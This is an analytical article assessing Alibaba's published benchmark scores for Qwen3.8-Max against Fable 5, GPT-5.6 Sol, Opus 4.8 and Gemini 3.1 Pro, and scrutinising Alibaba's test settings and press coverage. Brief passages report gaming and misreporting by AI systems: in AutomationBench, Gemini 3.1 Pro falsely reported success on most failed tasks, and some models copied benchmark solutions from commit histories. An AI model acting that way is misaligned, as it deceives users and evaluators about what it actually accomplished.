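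In Alibaba's table, Fable 5 leads Qwen3.8-Max by 15.3 points on FrontierSWE, its largest lead on any coding test scored out of 100. Qwen3.8-Max is 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Alibaba left GPT-5.6 Sol's entry empty because the official leaderboard had no averaged result for it on 3 August. Proximal has since replaced the benchmark with a second version, with 34 tasks and 20 hours allowed for each. Its main result is an ordinary average on a scale of 0 to 100, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, so newer scores measure how much of the work a model did.

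NL2Repo-Bench also involves large projects, but the model has to build the whole code repository from only a written description. Alibaba blocked commands that would download the software the model was supposed to write. Qwen3.8-Max scored 55.9, 13.5 points behind Opus 4.8, the only competitor with a score. This is its worst result against Opus 4.8 in the coding part of the table, so its trouble with large projects extends to code it writes from scratch.

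### Code from research papers

PaperBench, created by OpenAI, tests whether a model can reproduce the work in a machine-learning paper from scratch. In the full version, testers run the model's code and check whether its results match those in the paper. Alibaba used a lighter version, Code-Dev, which grades only the code. The grader was another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which checked whether the code implemented what the paper describes.

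If a paper introduces a new way to train an image classifier and reports that errors fall by a fifth, a model earns marks under Code-Dev for writing the training method, the data preparation and the comparison with older methods. Nobody runs the code to check whether errors fall by a fifth. A grader that only reads the code can easily miss a mistake that shows up only in the results, such as a wrong setting that stops the classifier from learning.

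Qwen3.8-Max has the highest score in the table, 93.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5 and Fable 5 at 88.8. Alibaba averaged three runs of up to 12 hours each. The result is good evidence that the model can read a technical paper closely and turn all of it into plausible code, but not that it can reproduce research. All three scores are high enough that a few disputed judgements by the grader could change the order.

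Qwen3.8-Max did much worse on MLS-Bench-Lite, the short version of another benchmark of machine-learning work. It scored 41.0, its lowest result on the coding benchmarks, almost nine points behind Fable 5 and about five behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 also scored slightly higher. Alibaba gave its model five hours per task and took the competitors' scores from the official leaderboard. No model in the table reached 50, so MLS-Bench-Lite leaves much more room for differences between models than PaperBench in Code-Dev mode.

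### Android apps and Alibaba's own tests

AndroidBench tests Android programming. Alibaba used the 95 public tasks and averaged three attempts at each. Qwen3.8-Max scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent of one task, and trailed Fable 5 by the equivalent of nine tasks.

The other four coding benchmarks are in-house, so nobody outside Alibaba can easily check the tasks or the marking.

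**QwenSWEBench** tests general software engineering. Models have up to eight hours per task, and the score is an average over three attempts. Fable 5 leads with 86.3, followed by Opus 4.8 and then Qwen3.8-Max with 80.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5.

**QwenQoderBench** is meant to reflect customers' experience of using a model in Qoder. It has a six-hour time limit and allows five attempts per task. The top four models rank in the same order as on QwenSWEBench.

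**QwenReactBench** asks for web projects built with React, a widely used toolkit for making web pages interactive. The requests are in English and Chinese and fall into seven categories. Software displays each finished page, and a grader model that can process images judges the pages. Alibaba turns the judgements into Elo-style ratings, in which the gap between two models gives the expected share of wins. On the usual Elo scale:

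expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Qwen3.8-Max's rating is 46 points below Fable 5's and 160 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it should win about 43 percent of comparisons with Fable 5 and about 72 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

**QwenSVGBench** works the same way, but the models draw pictures in SVG, a format that describes an image's shapes and colours in code. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first, and Qwen3.8-Max should beat Fable 5 in about 53 percent of comparisons.

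A developer that writes its own tests can choose tasks that suit its model, deliberately or not. But Fable 5 beats Qwen3.8-Max on three of Alibaba's four in-house tests, so it is unlikely that Alibaba designed them to produce a win over Anthropic. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less convincing. Qwen3.8-Max beats it on three of the four in-house tests, but on only three of the six that outsiders designed. Qwen3.8-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.2 points on QwenSWEBench but trails it by 16.4 on DeepSWE, which also tests software engineering. The DeepSWE result deserves more weight because outsiders can download and run the test.

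### Strengths, weaknesses and the gain over Qwen3.7-Max

Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, PaperBench and QwenSVGBench. Every leading model scores close to full marks on the first two, and on the third a model grades pictures. Fable 5 leads by more than ten points on SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and FrontierSWE, which require a model to write a lot of code that passes tests it has not seen. Those three results are more relevant than Qwen3.8-Max's narrow wins to anyone choosing a model for large changes to existing software. Fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's scores. They occurred on 35 percent of the tasks when Moonshot ran Fable 5 on a benchmark that includes programming for graphics processors.

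Qwen3.8-Max scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro but much lower on DeepSWE. These results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at long, loosely specified programming work, while the two are close on shorter changes with detailed instructions.

The improvement over Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, is much clearer, with Qwen3.8-Max ahead on all twelve coding tests. Its DeepSWE score rose from 21.6 to 56.6, or from about 24 tasks to 64. PaperBench rose by 28.2 points and Terminal-Bench by 12.1, and the FrontierSWE dominance score went from 40.7 to 73.5. In the in-house React and SVG comparisons, the new model should beat the old one about three times in four. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by only 2.2 points, so Alibaba seems to have improved the model's ability to carry out work much more than its academic knowledge.

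The gains are uneven, though. Scores rose by only 7.1 points on SWE-bench Pro and 8.7 on NL2Repo-Bench. Being better at long tasks would explain the jumps on DeepSWE and FrontierSWE, but not the small gain on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests building whole repositories. Training on test material could also cause a sudden jump, and a developer could in principle do this with DeepSWE because Datacurve packages each task with its hidden tests and reference solution. There is no evidence that Alibaba did, and the gains of 17.3 points on QwenSWEBench and 18.6 on AndroidBench suggest that much of the improvement is general.

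*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), a later test, gave the models 100 tasks that experts had written for codebases the models hadn't seen. It found no reliable difference between Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6, which all scored clearly below Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5.

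## How did it score on long tasks and computer use?

Alibaba's first table has nine tests of office work and web search under the heading "General Agent", and its second has twelve tests that depend on seeing a screen or a picture. Qwen3.8-Max comes close to Fable 5 on most of the office tests, but beats it on only one of the eight General Agent tests where both have scores. It narrowly leads on the best-known test of computer use but is far behind on the newer version of that test.

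Qwen published these General Agent scores, all out of 100. For Agents' Last Exam, the first figure is the share of tasks that earned full marks and the second is the average mark.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWorkBench | 74.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| WorkSpaceBench | 67.7 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 61.4 |
| JobBench | 53.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 31.3 |
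| SkillsBench | 70.2 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27.0 / 52.4 | no score | 30.6 / 53.6 | 27.0 / 45.1 | 11.8 / 31.1 |
| Automation-Bench | 27.3 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 14.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 72.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| WideSearch | 81.9 | 81.2 | no score | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 56.2 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 53.5 |

### Office and business work

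CoWorkBench is Alibaba's own benchmark for long tasks in computer science, finance, law, medicine and other fields. Qwen3.8-Max scores 1.1 points below Fable 5 and 3.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps are hard to interpret because Alibaba does not say how many tasks the benchmark contains or how they are graded.

In WorkSpaceBench, the model gets a worker's files and has to find the ones it needs for a job. This is almost certainly the public benchmark described in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), which has 388 tasks and 20,476 files. Some of its workspaces contain several old versions of a file, according to *ShellBench* (2026), so an agent that opens the wrong one can get the whole job wrong. A second AI agent marks the results against about 19 criteria per task. People working with tools scored 80.7 percent, and the best AI agent in May scored about 60. Qwen3.8-Max scored 67.7, one point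 behind Fable 5 and two ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks, across 35 occupations, of the kind people would like to hand over to AI. The tasks are based on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take on each of their duties. In a reporter's task, the model works from files that may contradict each other. It compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, works out where pollution exceeded the limits, identifies the communities most at risk and prepares material for publication.

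A grader model checks about 36 yes-or-no criteria per task, which Li and colleagues grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. The model earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion in the chain:

task score = weight of the chains passed in full ÷ total weight

If a task has three chains with weights of 5, 3 and 2, a model that misses one criterion in the first chain can score at most 50 percent.

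Qwen3.8-Max is four points behind Fable 5 on JobBench but eight ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, its largest lead over that model on the General Agent benchmarks. In May, the best of 36 combinations of model and harness scored 45.9 on the harder half of JobBench's tasks. Alibaba does not say whether it used that half or the full set.

SkillsBench tests how well models use "skills", written instructions and files for a particular kind of job. Each task comes with these skills, and a program checks the outcome (Li, Liu and colleagues, *SkillsBench*, 2026). According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the tasks range from science and finance to office work. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-Max by about three of the 87 tasks, and Fable 5 leads it by less than one.

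Automation-Bench tests whether a model can take the right actions in business software. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026), who work at the software-integration company Zapier, simulated 47 applications, including email, calendars and customer databases. In one task, a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event overlap. The model has to check a spreadsheet to see which has priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with both ID numbers to a Slack channel.

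The agent first searches for the commands each application accepts. It then lists the two events, reads the policy, checks the inbox for an email that overrides it, changes one title and posts the message. A program inspects the applications afterwards. There is no partial credit, so an agent that reschedules the right meeting but leaves out an ID gets nothing. Other checks catch agents that try to cover every possibility, for example by emailing the whole company instead of one person.

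Alibaba used the 600 public tasks. *AssetForge* (2026) gives the official measure as pass@1, with at most 50 responses per task. Qwen3.8-Max completed about 164 tasks, Fable 5 about 175 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 178, so the models are close, but none is reliable. Failures can also be hard to notice. When Shepard and Salimans tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, it wrongly reported success in 91 percent of its failures. It scored 9.6 percent, but on a harder, private set of tasks, so that result is not comparable with Alibaba's.

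Toolathlon also involves several applications at once, many of them real. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes 108 tasks across 32 applications, which take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. In one, the agent collects students' homework from an email inbox, runs each Python file, and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software. If a student has sent several versions, only the latest counts. Each task has its own script to check the result.

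The best model in 2025 succeeded on 38.6 percent of the original Toolathlon tasks. Alibaba used a later version, Toolathlon Verified. Qwen3.8-Max scored 72.5 on it, 22.8 points above Qwen3.7-Max but below Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5's lead over Qwen3.8-Max would be about six tasks if the new version has as many tasks as the original.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) takes its tasks from projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent works on a remote computer with the software that the job requires. The paper's example of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah into a video of another race, which means cutting out the animal, tracking its movement and matching the colours.

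Most tasks have a condition that the result must meet to earn any marks. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the finished shape. A model passes a task only if it earns full marks. If it earns 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on four tasks, its pass rate is 25 percent and its average mark is 0.5.

Qwen3.8-Max's results look much like that example. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on both measures. Opus 4.8 passed the same share of tasks as Qwen3.8-Max but had a lower average, so Qwen3.8-Max got further on the tasks it did not finish.

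Alibaba gives no result for Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on this benchmark, but Sun and colleagues tested both. Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent of the public tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 14.1 percent in one harness and 15.8 percent in another. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent in these experiments but 27.0 percent in Alibaba's table, so the tasks or the setup must have differed, and the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Qwen3.7-Max, however, has the same score in both, 11.8 percent. Alibaba may have copied it from the earlier experiments, in which case its table probably overstates Qwen3.8-Max's improvement.

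Qwen3.8-Max scored 6.3 to 22.8 points higher than its predecessor on the seven office and business tests. Alibaba credits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The company varied the tasks, folders and harnesses so the model would not depend on one setup. According to The Decoder, an internal index of more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725 as Alibaba added practice environments, peaked at around 4,000 environments, then dipped slightly.

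### Web search

WideSearch tests whether a model can collect many simple facts without missing any. It has 100 tasks in English and 100 in Chinese (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One asks for every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows.

Alibaba reports an average *item F1*, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct entries that the model found:

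F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that missed 100 of the 533 concerts but made no other mistakes would have 100 percent precision, 81 percent recall and an F1 of 90, but nobody could rely on its table as a complete list. Wong and colleagues found that item F1 could approach 80 with enough attempts, while the best system got an entire table right only about 5 percent of the time. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a newer search system with an F1 of 80.3 for single items but only 56.5 for whole rows.

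Qwen3.8-Max's score of 81.9 therefore means that it got most entries right, but probably didn't get most tables entirely right. This is the only General Agent result where it beats Fable 5, but the lead is just 0.7 points, and Alibaba ran the two models in different harnesses.

Tools raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam by similar amounts. Qwen3.8-Max gained 12.6 points, Fable 5 11.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.8. Fable 5 still leads Qwen3.8-Max by 8.3 points, or about 200 questions on the full exam, so the tools do not make up for the difference in knowledge or reasoning. Alibaba does not say which tools the models used. If they included web search, some models might have found the exam's published questions and answers.

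### Computer use

In a typical computer-use test, the model receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then receives a new screenshot. It continues until it considers the task finished. Tabbit's copy of the launch post gives these results for work with screens and images:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 76.2 |
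| OSWorld 2.0, full / partial credit | 19.4 / 46.7 | no score / 66.1 | no score / 62.6 | 7.8 / 30.6 |
| ScreenSpot Pro | 84.5 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 68.1 |
| WebArena-Verified | 66.8 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 64.3 |
| AndroidWorld | 85.3 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 70.7 |
| MobileWorld | 77.8 | 85.5 | 76.9 | 58.1 |
| ClawEval-MM, pass@3 / average | 77.2 / 74.8 | 81.2 / 77.5 | 81.2 / 78.9 | 50.5 / 55.2 |
| Vision2Web | 69.0 | 70.5 | 62.1 | no score |
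| QwenBlenderBench | 69.9 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 23.0 |
| Parametric CAD Bench | 91.5 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 73.5 |
| RecreationBench | 51.7 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 16.2 |
| PresentBench | 79.6 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 55.4 |

华尔街见闻 reported the same scores for Qwen3.8-Max and Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, AndroidWorld and Parametric CAD Bench on launch day.

OSWorld has about 400 tasks in desktop programs. After each task, a script checks the state of the computer, for instance whether a file has the right contents. On the Verified version, Qwen3.8-Max leads Fable 5 by 1.1 points, or about four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.9. This result is probably the basis for the headline claim in VentureBeat's *Qwen3.8-Max arrives with a bold claim* that the model outperforms both rivals on "agentic computer use".

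On the newer OSWorld 2.0, however, Qwen3.8-Max trails its rivals. Counting partial credit, it is almost 20 points behind Fable 5 and 16 behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also trails Opus 4.8, which scored 54.8. Qwen3.8-Max completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks in full, so this version leaves much more room for differences between models. That makes the result better evidence than a one-point lead on a test where three rivals score above 83.

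Fable 5 also beats Qwen3.8-Max on web and phone tasks. On WebArena-Verified, which tests work in web applications, Qwen3.8-Max trails Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. On tests of work in phone apps, Fable 5 leads Qwen3.8-Max by 3.5 points on AndroidWorld and 7.7 on MobileWorld, and GPT-5.6 Sol trails both models.

Qwen3.8-Max does better at making things. It has the highest score on Parametric CAD Bench, which tests computer-aided design, and leads by less than half a point on QwenBlenderBench, Alibaba's own test of using the 3D program Blender. It comes a close second to Fable 5 on Vision2Web, where the models build web pages and GPT-5.4 judges the pages. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead on PresentBench, a test of making slides.

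Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 on three of the twelve rows and GPT-5.6 Sol on eight. It beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on all eleven rows where Gemini has a score. Outsiders need Alibaba's hosted model to repeat these tests, because the open checkpoint cannot process screenshots.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro on images, documents and video

Alibaba's other scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from tests of visual understanding. Where a row has two figures, the second is the score with a code-execution tool, except on OCR-Bench-V2, where the figures are for English and Chinese.

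| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning about images* | | |
| MMMU-Pro | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| MathVision | 95.2 / 97.7 | 87.4 / 95.7 |
| BabyVision | 82.0 / 91.3 | 55.9 / 68.3 |
| HLE-VL, with tools | 52.2 | 43.9 |
| ZeroBench, pass@5 | 24.0 / 49.0 | 17.0 / 23.0 |
| ZeroBench-Sub | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| LogicVista | 91.9 | 82.6 |
| HiPhO | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| PhyX | 83.5 | 79.4 |
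| SLAKE | 90.8 | 82.9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| PMC-VQA | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| *Documents and office files* | | |
| CharXiv | 88.4 / 93.5 | 84.4 / 89.9 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | 92.1 | 90.0 |
| OCR-Bench-V2 | 74.2 / 68.3 | 64.6 / 58.2 |
| CC-OCR-Bench-V2 | 79.6 | 68.9 |
| MTVQA-Test | 56.6 | 54.3 |
| MADQA | 91.8 | 81.1 |
| QwenVisualOffice | 44.6 | 39.6 |
| *Real scenes and space* | | |
| RealWorldQA | 88.0 | 83.5 |
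| ERQA | 77.8 | 68.0 |
| LingoQA | 84.8 | 66.8 |
| SURDS | 77.8 | 64.0 |
| *Perception* | | |
| SimpleVQA | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| WorldVQA | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| MMStar | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| PerceptionBench | 63.5 | 56.2 |
| CountQA | 82.4 | 72.8 |
| RefAdv-S | 80.2 | 71.9 |
| Dense200 | 87.0 | 69.7 |
| COCO | 78.7 | 72.4 |
| VisFactor | 60.8 | 39.8 |
| VLMsAreBiased | 88.3 | 74.1 |
| *Video* | | |
| VideoMME, with subtitles | 90.4 | 86.7 |
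| VideoMME v2, with subtitles | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| VideoMMMU | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| MMVU | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| MLVU | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| TVBench | 81.9 | 73.0 |
| LVBench | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on only two of these 40 tests, each by less than a point. Alibaba's figures are therefore strong evidence that Qwen3.8-Max is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at visual work.

Qwen3.8-Max also does much better against Fable 5 on tests of images, documents and video than on agentic work. It leads on 32 of the 38 such tests for which Fable 5 has scores, including three video tests that Gemini did not take in the total. But Fable 5 leads on all three video tests that add a memory system or web search.

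### Demonstrations of long runs

Alibaba also published several much longer runs, some lasting days. Most are single examples, and only RecreationBench has published scores for the American rivals:

| Demonstration | Result | Other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended programming | 265 commits in about 16 days | none reported |
| Research run | a paper's findings reproduced and improved on in about 125 hours | none reported |
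| Data contest | ahead of 458 of 526 human teams | none reported |
| Circuit design | 8,298 gates cut to 678 | some, but not named |
| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 turned into ¥416,252 | GLM 5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and others not named |
| RecreationBench | 51.7 out of 100 | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Plus |

In the programming run, which Alibaba describes as internal testing, the model built a harness called oh-my-cli from an empty folder. Requests from users and developers went into a public list of issues. The model picked an issue, wrote the code, ran the tests and merged the change if they passed. If something failed, the issue went back for repair. By 30 July, the project had 151 issues, 127 proposed changes and 265 commits, or saved changes to the code. The run shows that the model can keep a project going for two weeks without a programmer. The number of commits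 doesn't measure the software's quality, since the model also adds commits when it fixes its own mistakes.

The model started the research run with a paper on choosing training data, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, and a set of graphics processors. It wrote 7,600 lines of code and took about 37 hours to reproduce the paper's six main findings. It then spent about 88 hours testing 18 ideas of its own, and the best beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of competition math problems.

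Unlike Alibaba's PaperBench test, this run required working experiments as well as working code. It is good evidence that the model can carry out a research project from start to finish. The 2.7-point improvement on AIME24 is less convincing, because the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem, and the best of 18 ideas may look better than the original partly by luck.

In the data contest, the model had 24 hours to build a system that identifies what customers want, based on their messages and screenshots. It made 45 submissions, using the result of each to adjust the next, and raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.853. It did better than 87 percent of the human teams, while 68 teams matched or beat it.

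Alibaba's examples of office work are weaker evidence. In one, the model marked 1,284 clauses as relevant in hundreds of legal documents within an hour. Alibaba does not say how many relevant clauses the model missed or how many it marked wrongly. In another, about 330 copies of the model, working in parallel, ran about 6,000 tests of investment signals on past data. With that many tests, some signals will look profitable by chance.

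The circuit was part of a chip for encryption. Alibaba gave the model an outline with no working logic and asked it to use as few gates as possible, gates being the basic elements of a digital circuit. The model's first working version had 8,298 gates. It then replaced a large divider with a small circuit that divides by repeated shifting and subtraction, which removed 6,288 gates in one step. Over about 500 rounds of work, it merged duplicate parts and reached 678 gates. Random tests checked that the answers stayed correct, and layout software estimated that the chip area had shrunk by 81 percent.

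The 92 percent reduction is large partly because the first version was so wasteful. An expert might have started with the smaller kind of divider, which typically saves space by taking more steps per calculation. Alibaba says that 678 was the best result among the models it tested, but it doesn't give gate counts for the others in its text. Still, the run shows that the model can find improvements even after hundreds of steps.

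E-Commerce Bench simulates a year of running online shops, using anonymised data from Alibaba's marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. The model chooses products, negotiates with nearly 600 suppliers, sets prices and handles returns. It also has to avoid 152 fraudulent suppliers and cope with events such as typhoons. The score is the cash left at the end. Qwen3.8-Max finished with 4.16 times its starting money, compared with about three times for GLM 5.2 and 1.65 times for Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba's text gives no results for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Kimi K3, so these results don't show whether Qwen3.8-Max would beat them at running a shop.

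In RecreationBench, another of Alibaba's in-house tests, a model has to rebuild an existing application without seeing its code or using the internet. The model clicks and types in the original to learn how it behaves, writes its own version, and compares the two as it goes. The applications run on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Alibaba described Qwen3.8-Max's result as "frontier-level". Qwen3.8-Max scored 4.1 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 35.5 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 4.4 below Fable 5.

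## Do Alibaba's figures show that it matched or beat its rivals?

Alibaba's scores put Qwen3.8-Max behind Fable 5 on text, coding and agentic work, and about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Images, documents and video were the only areas where it led Fable 5 on most tests. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not in Alibaba's first table, but their makers and OpenAI published scores on some of the same tests. Those scores suggest that Qwen3.8-Max was behind Kimi K3 on most text-based work and far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at programming.

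### Wins and losses

The simplest check is to count wins across the 31 rows of Qwen's model card. Any lead counts as a win, however small, and the count uses the share of tasks passed for Agents' Last Exam. The last column leaves out the five tests that Alibaba wrote and ran itself.

| Opponent | Shared rows | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins / ties / losses without in-house tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
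| Fable 5 | 26 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 6 / 2 / 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 9 / 1 / 13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 17 / 1 / 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 26 / 0 / 0 |

Of the 24 rows where either Qwen3.8-Max or Fable 5 scored higher, Qwen3.8-Max won 7 and lost 17. If the two models were equally good and the rows were independent, Qwen3.8-Max would win seven or fewer about 3 percent of the time. The real chance is somewhat higher because the rows overlap: Humanity's Last Exam appears twice, and several other rows test similar programming skills.

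The in-house tests matter more in the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. They account for four of Qwen3.8-Max's 13 wins, and excluding them changes a near-even result to 9 wins and 13 losses. Qwen3.8-Max also beats each rival on PLawBench, which Alibaba employees helped write.

The size of the gaps also matters, because a count of wins gives a 0.7-point lead the same weight as a 19.3-point one. Fable 5 leads Qwen3.8-Max by more than five points on nine of their 24 shared tests scored out of 100, and trails by that much only on IFBench. Qwen3.8-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by more than five points on IFBench, JobBench and QwenSWEBench, and trails it by more than five on DeepSWE and MLS-Bench-Lite. The two models are within three points of each other on 14 of their 26 shared tests scored out of 100.

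In Alibaba's second table, which covers images, video and computer use, Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 on 35 of the 50 rows where both have scores. Across both tables, it wins 42 of 76 rows. But that total depends on how many tests of each kind Alibaba chose to list, and 38 of the 50 rows from the second table are about understanding images, documents or video. These results are a good reason to consider Qwen3.8-Max for reading charts, but the first table is the better guide for writing software.

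### What Alibaba and the press claimed

In July, Alibaba ranked Qwen3.8-Max second only to Fable 5. The scores don't support that ranking, since they show 13 wins and 14 losses against GPT-5.6 Sol. In its August press release, Alibaba claimed only "frontier-level" capabilities, which scores can't disprove because the phrase has no agreed meaning.

Journalists made stronger claims. Punto Informatico ran the headline *Qwen3.8-Max di Alibaba supera GPT-5.6 Sol e Fable 5* ("Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max surpasses GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5"), which is true of some tests but not of most. 华尔街见闻 called the model's coding and general agent results on par with Fable 5's, citing PaperBench, CoWorkBench and WideSearch. Qwen3.8-Max leads or comes close on those three, but it trails Fable 5 by more than 12 points on SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and FrontierSWE.

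ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) collected other outlets' reports. One said that Qwen3.8-Max outperformed leading American systems on several coding, multimodal and engineering benchmarks but trailed on some tests of general reasoning. This is misleading about its weaknesses, because although it does trail on Humanity's Last Exam, its largest deficits against Fable 5 are in coding, where it lost eight of eleven rows. Another summary, that its scores were comparable to Fable 5's and occasionally better, is more accurate. It won seven of 26 rows, but a gap of 15 points is too large to call comparable.

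### Whom the test settings favour

Alibaba explained its methods in 20 notes under the table. Some of its choices probably helped its own model, and others helped the competition.

| Test | What Alibaba did | Whom it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | ran Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code; used rivals' best published scores | rivals |
| SWE-bench Pro | corrected faulty tasks | Qwen3.8-Max, if rivals' scores come from the uncorrected test |
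| DeepSWE 1.1 | reported the better of two harnesses | Qwen3.8-Max |
| QwenSWEBench, QwenQoderBench, QwenReactBench | used Claude Code | Claude models over GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SkillsBench | used OpenCode for Qwen models, Claude Code for Claude models, Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol | unclear |
| WideSearch | used Qwen-Agent for Qwen models, Claude Code for the others | Qwen3.8-Max |
| PaperBench | used Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Claude models, if anyone |
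| PLawBench, $OneMillion-Bench | used Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently as judge | no model in the table |

For Terminal-Bench, Alibaba ran its own model in Claude Code and allowed up to five hours per task. For the other models, it used the best published score from any harness. Opus 4.8 gained from this rule. Alibaba lists it at 84.6, a result from Artificial Analysis, although Anthropic had measured 82.7 and OpenAI had listed 78.9.

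Fable 5's entry is more puzzling. Alibaba gives it 84.6, the same score as Opus 4.8. Moonshot AI cites the same source and harness (Terminus 2) and also gives Opus 4.8 a score of 84.6, but it gives Fable 5 88.0. Alibaba may have copied the wrong number, or Artificial Analysis may have changed its results between July and August. If 88.0 is correct, Qwen3.8-Max loses by 1.4 points instead of winning by two, and its record against Fable 5 falls to 6 wins, 2 ties and 18 losses.

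The choice of harness could also change the ranking in this row. According to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0 for its earlier model GPT-5.5. In mini-SWE-agent, the harness Anthropic used, the same model scored about 81 in one run and 83 in another. That difference of five to seven points is larger than any gap between Qwen3.8-Max, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Alibaba's table.

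Alibaba wrote that it had corrected problematic tasks in SWE-bench Pro and evaluated all the models on the refined benchmark. But its scores for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol (80.0, 69.2 and 64.6) exactly match those in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which came out almost four weeks earlier. Correcting the tasks should have changed at least one of these scores.

The most likely explanation is that Alibaba copied the rivals' scores from results on the original test. If it ran only its own model on the corrected version, Qwen3.8-Max had an advantage. Qwen3.8-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 23 tasks, so if the corrections let it pass 23 more, they would account for the whole lead. Its real deficit against Fable 5 would then be larger than the 12.3 points in the table. But the note could be wrong instead, and Alibaba may have run every model on the original tasks.

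Many of the benchmark's 731 public tasks needed repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final check by a researcher found 200 of them broken, and a panel of software engineers found 249. Some tests rejected working code because it lacked details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

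OpenAI had a reason to dislike this test, on which Fable 5 scored 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6. It published the audit the day before it launched GPT-5.6, and the programmer Simon Willison suggested that the gap in scores might explain the timing. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

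On DeepSWE, Alibaba tried Qwen3.8-Max in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent and reported the higher score, which came from Claude Code. Picking the better of two results tends to inflate a score even if the harness makes no difference, because one run will usually score higher by chance. With 113 tasks, the average gain would be about 2.6 points if the two runs were independent, but both used the same tasks, so it was probably smaller. Even with this advantage, Qwen3.8-Max trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 13 points.

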